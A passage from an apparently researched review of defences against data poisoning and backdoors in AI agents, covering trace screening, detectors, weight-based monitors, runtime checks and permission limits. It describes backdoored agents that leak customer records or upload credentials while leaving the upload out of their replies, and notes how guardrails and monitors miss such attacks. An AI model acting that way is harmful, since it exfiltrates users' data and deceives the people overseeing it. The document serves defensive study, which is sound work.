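GPT-OSS-Safeguard detects 7.8% of poisoned conversations in retail data, so a data provider would have to plant about 109 to get 100 past the screen. That number would rise to 326 at a detection rate of 69.3% and 2,000 at 95%. A data provider can easily plant the extra samples.

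### Simple counts and random checks

A much simpler check, counting how often each command appears, might have found the poison in these experiments. Boisvert and colleagues added a command for calling outside services. The agents that produced the published NNetNav traces didn't have this command, so in the directly poisoned web data only the malicious steps should use it. At a 5% poison rate, the count would show about 2,250 uses. The tool that leaks customer records in the retail conversations also seems to have been added for the attack.

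Boisvert and colleagues report no such check. This kind of check would be less useful for agents that routinely contact many services, and an attacker could also leak data through a tool the agent already uses, such as email.

Reading a random selection of conversations is also cheap. The chance that n of them include at least one poisoned conversation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The lowest poison rate that worked reliably in the retail experiments was 2.5%. At that rate, a reviewer who reads 119 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. If the same 100 poisoned conversations were hidden among 100,000, the reviewer would have to read almost 3,000 for the same chance. The reviewer would also have to recognise that the conversation was poisoned, and Boisvert and colleagues did not test human reviewers.

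*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an automated reviewer on datasets for fine-tuning chat models. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4, looked at examples one at a time and gave the whole dataset a risk score. The test included eight malicious datasets, chosen because content moderation did not catch them, and five harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the reviewer detected the malicious datasets in 23.1% of audits when it could only view the data, and in 56.2% when it had further tools, including access to the model before and after fine-tuning.

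Data alone was least helpful against a few kinds of attack, including one in which 1% of the examples were harmful and the rest were ordinary. Poisoned agent traces are similarly sparse. They might be easier to spot because they contain an actual harmful call, but the study did not include any such traces.

### Judging a whole run against the user's goal

A guardrail model that hasn't learned to judge whole runs can miss unsafe ones even when it receives the complete run. *ATBench* (2026) tests safety judges on 1,000 synthetic tool-using runs, 497 of them unsafe. Every model received the complete run, but Qwen3Guard recognised only 0.4% of the unsafe ones. A likely explanation, given in *AgentDoG* (2026), is that developers train many guardrail models on single prompts and short chats, not on long runs with tools.

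GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, flagged 87.1% of the unsafe runs. Only 68.5% of its flags were correct, which implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe runs. Precision would be lower in a real dataset, where far fewer than half of the runs are unsafe. At these rates, if 200 of 4,000 conversations were poisoned, as in the retail experiments, GPT-5.4 would flag 174 poisoned conversations and about 1,500 clean ones, so about 10% of its flags would be correct.

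Yet deleting everything GPT-5.4 flagged might work. Only 26 poisoned conversations would remain, and in the direct-poisoning experiments even 40 had no effect. The developer would also lose about two-fifths of the clean data, a large loss but one that may be tolerable when a teacher agent can collect more. These estimates assume that GPT-5.4 would classify the retail conversations as well as it classified the ATBench runs. An attacker could also respond by planting 800 conversations, about 100 of which would remain after screening.

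Training a small model specifically to judge runs has had mixed results. On an earlier ATBench of 500 runs, the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG caught 95.6% of the unsafe runs and flagged about 10% of the safe ones. The same pipeline generated both those runs and AgentDoG's training data, though with different tools. On the larger and harder version of ATBench, AgentDoG caught 88.9% of the unsafe runs but flagged about 60% of the safe ones. A developer would therefore need to measure a judge's false-positive rate on their own traces before relying on it.

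Judging a whole run and judging its individual steps also seem to be partly separate skills. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that AgentDoG's training raised its average score on whole runs but lowered it on single steps. StepGuard's model, trained on both, correctly judged 84.8% of steps and 83.0% of runs. No published work tests either model on poisoned training data.

A judge also needs the user's goal, which NNetNav's labelling model infers only after the agent has acted. If the labelling model treated a malicious step as part of the task, the inferred goal would make that step look legitimate.

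### Finding the step where a run goes wrong

When a whole run gets a single verdict, the developer can't tell which page or tool to distrust. AgentDrift is meant to help by labelling every step. Its 12,536 runs contain 71,024 steps, and the labels distinguish ordinary steps, injections the agent obeys, the hijacked steps that follow, and injections the agent resists.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested how many attacks a detector could find from superficial clues. Their simple statistical model used six features, including the number of suspicious keywords and whether the agent contacted anyone outside the user's organisation. It found 55.4% of the attacked runs and wrongly flagged 10.5% of the ordinary ones. The detection rate depended heavily on how the attack unfolded:

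| What the agent did after the injection | Attacks found |
|---|---|
| Served the attacker for the rest of the run | 88.0% |
| Continued the user's task, with one harmful step later | 23.1% |
| Served the attacker for one or two steps, then returned to the task | 8.2% |

Poisoned retail conversations are most like the attacks in the last row, because the agent makes one malicious call and then finishes the customer's task.

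Suspicious keywords did not reliably distinguish attacks from harmless runs. At least one appeared in 97.3% of the harmless runs that Pinjari and Saint-Germain had designed to look like attacks, but in only 71.0% of the real attacks. When the language model Llama-3.3-70B, which had also generated the traces, reviewed these 1,500 harmless runs, it rejected 1,494, often because their content looked suspicious.

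Detectors trained on the step labels might do better, but Pinjari and Saint-Germain report no results for one. Anyone who trains one will also have to keep it from relying on the dataset's fictional people and companies, because in most subject areas particular ones appear mainly in one type of run. A lookup based only on those identities could tell attacked runs from the rest with 86.1% accuracy. The labels are also based on the assumption that an attack begins with an injected instruction. Directly poisoned traces don't contain one, so a detector would have to recognise the malicious call itself.

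### Replaying a run without the suspect content

In environment poisoning, if the developer removes the injected text and asks the teacher to choose its next action again, the malicious call should disappear. Several defenses for live agents use this idea:

- *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a system that keeps a second copy of the run, in which it weakens any instructions in outside content. It blocks a tool call if the agent, given that copy, would not make a similar one.
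- MELON, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain summarise, hides the user's task instead. If the agent still makes the same call, the call probably came from the outside content.
- *AgentSentry* (2026) combines the two, repeating a step with the user's request hidden, the outside content cleaned, or both.

Using these methods to screen training data is still an untested proposal. It would require at least one extra model call for each step checked, though a developer could save money by replaying only the steps that send data out or change something important.

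The replay would also have to account for the teacher's written reasoning. *CausalArmor* (2026) warns that cleaning the injected text is often not enough, because the agent may already have accepted the instruction in its earlier reasoning. Its method therefore hides that reasoning too, so the agent has to plan again from the user's request and the cleaned content.

Directly poisoned traces need a different comparison. An attacker wrote the malicious call into the trace, so a trusted model would probably not make that call even with the notice present, and removing the notice would change nothing. A screen could instead flag traces where a trusted model, shown the same history, never chooses the recorded action. But agents often have several reasonable next steps, so flagging every disagreement would discard many good traces. Checking only for unexplained data transfers would reduce this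 problem.

### Habits that survive filtering

All of these screens look for a harmful step. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether a student model could learn a teacher model's harmful behavior from traces that contain no such step.

A Llama-3.1-8B model developed a strong tendency to delete after being fine-tuned on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right answer. This teacher model then wrote 400 short plans for tasks that did not call for deletion, such as reading files or producing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 patterns for words like "remove" and "purge". A fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B was then trained on the remaining plans.

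The researchers did this three times and tested the students on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. Each task allowed both deletion and milder actions. In other tests, the agent could investigate first and its tool calls took effect.

Two control students served to separate the deletion habit from other effects of training. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks as the deleting teacher, but with a reversible action replacing each deletion.

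| Model | Destructive action first, plan only | Destructive action first, calls take effect | Runs that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Control student, random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Control student, reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The random-task student also became more destructive in the plan-only test, so a deletion habit explains only part of the increase. Dang and colleagues attribute the rest to the short plans, which teach a student to commit to an action immediately. The effect nearly vanished when agents could investigate first. The best estimate of the inherited habit is therefore the 20-point gap in the middle column between the deleting teacher's student and the student whose teacher chose reversible actions.

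The size of the effect is very uncertain. In the plan-only test, the three students of the deleting teacher chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials.

Having a language model audit the filtered plans didn't help. The audit removed one plan, and the students' average rate rose from 35.5% to 41.8%. One student's rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8% after that single removal, so the difference probably reflects the instability of training.

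Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmits the habit. The filter itself might contribute, because it removed 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the controls'. The set of surviving tasks could therefore contain a signal that isn't visible in any single plan. This can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed between larger models whose plans mostly survived the filter.

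Keyword filtering therefore doesn't reliably make traces from a harmful teacher safe. This is less worrying for environment poisoning, where the teacher has no harmful behavior of its own. In that case, the student learns from the malicious steps themselves, so a filter that caught all of them should work.

Unlike a backdoor, an inherited habit has no trigger and can arise without anyone planting it on purpose. It shows up in ordinary ambiguous tasks, so a developer can find it by testing the student on them. Dang and colleagues also trained teachers to prefer destruction only when a trigger phrase was present, but the students did not inherit this behaviour. The teachers had learned it only weakly, so stronger training might give a different result. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that a related attack on language models survived 11 defenses applied to the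 data and could plant behaviours triggered by a password.

### Recording and limiting sources

When nothing in a trace looks wrong, its origin may be the only clue that it was poisoned. Dang and colleagues recommend tracking which teacher a model learned from. For pretraining data, Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. Neither group tested its proposal as a defense.

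For agent traces, a useful record would list the teacher model, the data provider, and every page and tool that supplied an observation. A developer who found one poisoned trace could then remove the others from the same source. Grouping traces by source could also make a weak detector more useful. AprielGuard caught 3.19% of the directly poisoned web steps and flagged 0.62% of the clean ones. If one provider supplied 500 poisoned steps, AprielGuard would flag about 16, compared with about 3 in a set of 500 clean steps. The difference in flag rates would shrink if the provider mixed in many clean steps.

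The collecting software should keep this record itself rather than rely on the agent's account of its sources. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a live defense that gives a judge the user's request, the proposed action and the source of each value in that action. The judge's instructions include a warning that an agent may obey text it has read without naming that text as a source.

A developer could also limit how much of the data comes from any one website. No published experiment appears to have tested this, and even a limit of one per cent may be too high. In a dataset of 54,000 samples, it would allow 540 from one site, more than twice the 225 that had some effect in direct poisoning. If each nine-step run contained only one malicious step, just 60 of those 540 samples would be malicious, but an attacker might get the teacher to repeat the action. If the number of poisoned samples matters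 more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, the limit should be a fixed number of samples rather than a percentage.

Such a limit also requires data from many sites. NNetNav used only 20, so each supplied an average of 5% of the data. The limit would not stop an advert or script that appears on many sites, unless the developer also recorded and limited that shared content. It would do little to protect a shop's agent, because most of the agent's conversations depend on the same few tools.

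## Finding the backdoor in a trained agent or stopping it in use

If poisoned traces get past screening, the trained agent still passes almost every test, because ordinary tests don't contain the trigger and the developer doesn't know what it is. The developer can still look for signs of the backdoor in the model, check each action as the agent works, or limit what the agent can do.

### What ordinary tests miss

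In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured how little such tests reveal. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on software tasks in which the agent runs shell commands. The trigger was a date from a chosen year in the system prompt. In the poisoned traces, the agent ran the right command and a second one that uploaded the user's credentials, but its reply described only the legitimate work.

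The trained agents uploaded the credentials in at least 99.6% of triggered tests and, at the standard setting, never mentioned the upload. When the original models were shown the same upload in their context, they mentioned it more than 90% of the time. Reading an agent's own summary is therefore not a reliable way to check what it did.

Benchmark scores didn't reveal the backdoor either. Across 18 benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original. The smaller models fell about six points behind, but clean fine-tuning can also lower scores. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of a model trained the same way but without the poisoned traces.

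In a further 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, as Souly and colleagues had done for models that aren't agents. No run reached 90% attack success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples and didn't consistently depend on their share of the data. This supports the view that the count matters more than the proportion. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the earlier fine-tuning experiments, and the threshold is far above the 100 conversations that were enough for the retail agent. Chance in training also mattered, as four runs with the same mixture of data ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

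Using too much poisoned data makes a backdoor easier to find, because the model is more likely to show the backdoor behavior without the trigger. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor showed it on at most 2% of untriggered prompts. When poisoned examples did outnumber clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed at or below 2%.

### Drawing out the backdoor without its trigger

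A developer can make rare behaviour more common by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. A model gives each possible next token a score z and picks it with probability proportional to

exp(z / T)

where T is the temperature. Raising T from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds between two tokens, so odds of 1 to 1,000 become about 1 to 32. The table shows how often the agents in SilentCall uploaded credentials without the trigger:

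| Model | T = 0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, poisoned | 0.30% | 2.04% | 2.96% |
| 8 billion parameters, poisoned | 0.60% | 2.54% | 4.12% |
| 4 billion parameters, poisoned, then reinforcement learning | 0.00% | 0.98% | 2.06% |
| Clean twin | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

If a model uploads credentials on 2% of prompts, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one upload after about 150 prompts. Even at T = 0, where the model always takes its most probable token, five of the six poisoned models uploaded credentials at least twice in 1,000 untriggered prompts. A developer who inspected every command in a large ordinary test might have noticed these uploads.

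The researchers, though, searched the output for the exact command they had planted, while a developer would have to recognise an unknown malicious command among the odd ones that models produce at high temperature. The untriggered prompts also differed from the triggered ones only in the year. If the trigger were a paragraph on a web page, pages without it would resemble the triggered input less, and the agent might produce the planted command less often on those pages.

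Another approach is to recover the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, February 2026) presents a scanner that samples text from the suspect model without a prompt. The scanner relies on the model having memorised some poisoned examples, so that the trigger appears in the samples.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only 1 of 512 samples related to this topic, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This was a hard case because a topic has no fixed wording to memorise. The samples were also only 30 tokens long.

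Boisvert and colleagues suggest building on the scanner to detect backdoors in agents, but did not try it on their own agents. Agents may be difficult to scan because trainers usually mask the web pages and tool outputs that contain the trigger. Free sampling might therefore reveal the malicious action more readily than the trigger. The coding agents of Syros and colleagues could be an exception, because their training included reasoning that mentions the trigger.

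A search for a backdoor may not need to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger words could also set off harmful responses in backdoored chat models.

### Looking for unusual activity inside the model

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used internal features to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. But the researchers already had the triggers, and the backdoor only switched the model's language. Zhong and Raghunathan's method in *Watch the Weights* (2025) needs no triggered examples because it starts from the changes fine-tuning made to the weights.

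For a weight matrix W, they compute the change and split it into parts by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = W_after − W_before = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each uᵢ is a direction in the layer's output, and σᵢ measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the layer along it. The method assumes that the largest parts correspond to behaviours the model has newly acquired. It then works in three steps:

1. Take the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices in every layer, which gives 40 directions per layer.
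2. Run the model on ordinary input and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. This is the calibration.
3. In use, flag an input if any token falls outside a recorded range.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on Llama 2 models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. For most triggers, it detected all or nearly all attacks, with a false-positive rate below 1%. However, it detected only 66.7% of attacks on a model that responded to any one of three words. The paper's summary leaves out this result, giving a range of 93% to 100% for all nine set-ups. The researchers suspected that detection was lower because two of the words were common in the calibration chats. When they repeated the test with rarer words, detection rose only to 69.7%, so that explanation accounts for little of the gap.

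Boisvert and colleagues applied the method to their poisoned agents after further fine-tuning on clean data. It detected every attack, but it also flagged 97% of ordinary τ-Bench tasks and 100% of ordinary web tasks, so it did about as well as a monitor that flags everything.

The calibration data probably explain much of the difference. The chat study used 50,000 conversations from two broad collections and held out a tenth of them to measure false positives. For τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 samples from their clean fine-tuning data, most of it general tool-calling examples from Glaive. They conclude that the airline conversations looked abnormal by comparison.

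The number of samples matters as well as their type. Suppose the calibration has n − 1 samples and a new, harmless input comes from the same source. Along any one direction, the new input has a 1/n chance of being the highest of all n and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most

2t / n

With the published settings, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model would have about 1,000 directions to monitor. The bounds are then roughly

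- τ-Bench, with 1,000 samples: 2 × 1,000 / 1,000 = 200%
- web, with 10,000 samples: 2 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 20%

A bound above 100% guarantees nothing. If the directions varied independently, about 86% of harmless τ-Bench inputs would raise an alarm even with perfectly matched calibration data. The τ-Bench test therefore can't distinguish the effect of mismatched data from that of too little data.

Sample size can't explain a rate of 100% on the web tasks, even though the bound doubles if the monitor keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's, as the published version does. The calibration traces came from another dataset, Go-Browse, and must have differed from the test tasks in some way that affected the rate, although both came from WebArena.

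A mismatch doesn't always make the monitor fail. In the chat study, the false positive rate stayed below 0.4% on exam questions from a source outside the calibration data. A developer with tens of thousands of varied traces from their own agent might therefore get a usable monitor.

Developers would still need a copy of the model from before the attack. If they download a poisoned base model and compare their fine-tuned version with it, the difference contains only the changes from their own training. An attacker can disrupt the comparison by reordering the model's internal dimensions, although the weights would then differ from the original's by a suspiciously large amount. The monitor also widens its range after each alarm, so the same trigger may not set it off a second time.

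Pallakonda and colleagues compared how far the weights of the poisoned model and its clean twin had moved from those of the original model. By their measure, the poisoned model's weights had moved 2.2 times as far at 4 billion parameters and about 1.5 times as far at 8 billion. They trained only one clean twin of each size, so it is unclear how much two clean models would differ from each other.

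The audit requires the suspect model's training recipe and a clean version of its data, which someone who downloads a model rarely has. A developer who suspects one data provider can run the audit more easily, since they know the recipe and can use it to train a second model without that provider's traces.

### Checking actions while the agent works

A monitor that reads the agent's actions doesn't need to know the trigger, because the agent has to act to do harm. Boisvert and colleagues tried two guardrail systems in this role, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian. If either flagged an observation or an action, the task stopped. The attack success rates were:

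| Attack | No guardrail | LlamaFirewall | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct poisoning, retail (50% poisoned) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct poisoning, web (25% poisoned) | 100% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Environment poisoning, retail (5% poisoned) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Environment poisoning, web (2.3% poisoned) | 91.7% | 84.6% | 92.7% |

LlamaFirewall did better in some tests of the 3-billion-parameter agent on airline tasks, where it lowered attack success from 54.6% to 36.8% at the highest poison rate. It did not improve results in this way for the 7-billion-parameter agent on the same tasks.

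The filters the researchers switched on help explain the poor results. LlamaFirewall's filters checked for prompt injections, insecure code and hidden characters, and Granite Guardian's checked for jailbreaks and harmful or unethical content. None checked whether the agent was allowed to send a customer's record to a particular server.

The monitor in SilentCall comes closer to that question. A small classifier first rates each command as safe, a warning or critical, which takes about 4 milliseconds. A language model then reads the conversation behind each critical command and decides whether the user's request justifies it. Pallakonda and colleagues tested several versions on 10,007 commands:

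| Monitor | Malicious commands caught | Legitimate commands flagged | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

These false-positive rates are more informative than the detection rates. The test included thousands of different legitimate commands, but every malicious command was the same upload. The name of the upload's destination hinted at data theft, which may have made it easier to detect. An attack that sends a customer's record through a tool labelled as compliance logging would be a harder test. At a false-positive rate of 1.73%, an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 17 false alarms a day.

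*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReAgent, a defense in which the suspect agent checks itself. At every step, the agent's own model checks whether the action matches the thought written before it. After the task is over, the model uses only the thoughts to reconstruct the request they seem to serve, then compares it with the user's actual request.

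An attack that passes one check should fail the other. If only the action is malicious, it conflicts with the thought. If the thought also mentions the malicious aim, that aim should appear in the reconstructed request.

The tests covered three models on operating-system, database and shopping tasks. The checks missed malicious behaviour 2% to 48% of the time and wrongly flagged 3% to 24% of harmless runs. ReAgent worked best on databases, where the backdoor deleted rows that the user had asked to update. Shopping was harder because the malicious action fitted the request. The user asked for sneakers, and the agent bought a particular brand.

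A bigger weakness is that the second check runs only after the task is finished, when the data may already have leaked. This matters for recent reasoning models because, in tests by Syros and colleagues, the backdoor worked reliably only when the model stated the harmful command in its reasoning. The reasoning then matches the action, so the attack would probably pass the first check and only the second could catch it.

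Li, Liang and colleagues also tried to remove a backdoor from a database agent by training it for three passes on up to 3,000 clean, ordinary chats, but the attack still succeeded 93% of the time. This adds little evidence about whether further training removes backdoors, because the agent had already trained on 2,000 chats from the same collection while it learned the backdoor.

Some backdoor detectors for chatbots look for suspicious patterns in the probabilities a model gives to its output tokens. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works for agents that take many steps. The tokens the attacker wanted were slightly more probable on average, but the difference was small and varied between tasks. The paper suggests that ordinary reasoning and tool outputs dilute the signal. Most of the attacks manipulated the agent's plans, memory or tool outputs rather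 than its weights, so the result is only indirect evidence about backdoors from fine-tuning.

### Limiting what the agent can do

All of these monitors can misinterpret an action. Permissions avoid that problem because the software around the agent enforces them regardless of what the model outputs. If a retail agent can connect only to the shop's own services, it can't send a record to an unknown server, whether or not a trigger is present.

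A list of approved network destinations would stop the main attack in both of Boisvert and colleagues' test beds, as well as their attack that redirects the agent to an attacker's website. SilentCall's agents uploaded credentials to cloud storage, so to close that route the list would have to approve only the company's own storage account, not the whole provider. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) adds that the network must restrict both ordinary traffic and name lookups to approved destinations.

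Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. For example, a shop could give its agent access to only one customer's record, after that customer has proved who they are. A backdoor could then leak that record but not the whole database. An agent that never handles payments needs no tool for making them, and an agent can't leak credentials it can't read.

When the job requires a sensitive action, the software can ask the user to confirm it. The request should show the actual command and its destination rather than the agent's description, since the SilentCall agents left the upload out of their replies. But users may stop reading these requests. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to go from reviewing carefully to approving automatically as an agent keeps producing correct results.

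Confirmation also has to cover the harmful step. Li et al. (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, describe a demonstration in which the security firm Mitiga Labs published an agent add-on presented as a testing tool. The add-on read a developer's entire codebase and sent it to an outside server. This took four interactions with the user, but reading a file required no confirmation, and the audit log stayed empty. The attack came from the add-on, not the model's weights, but a backdoored agent with the same access could do the same. Li et al. argue that an add-on should declare in advance which files and network destinations it needs, so that a monitor can compare its behaviour with the declaration.

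The table sets these limits beside the malicious actions from the experiments:

| Malicious action | What can block it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data to an attacker's server | Approved destinations | Emailing the data or posting it on an approved site |
| Downloading and running a script | Approved destinations | Running a script from an approved code host |
| Transferring money or changing a password | Removing the tool, or confirmation | Actions that the user approves without reading |
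| Deleting files | Restricted file access, or confirmation | Deleting the files the agent is working on |
| Favouring a brand or writing insecure code | None of these limits | The whole attack |

Boisvert and colleagues similarly expect that when an agent's network access is restricted, an attacker will turn to actions such as deleting data, changing permissions or sending sensitive content through an approved email tool. To stop the email, a developer would also have to restrict who the agent can email. That is practical for a shop's agent that writes only to the customer it is serving, but much less so for a general assistant whose job includes writing to new people.
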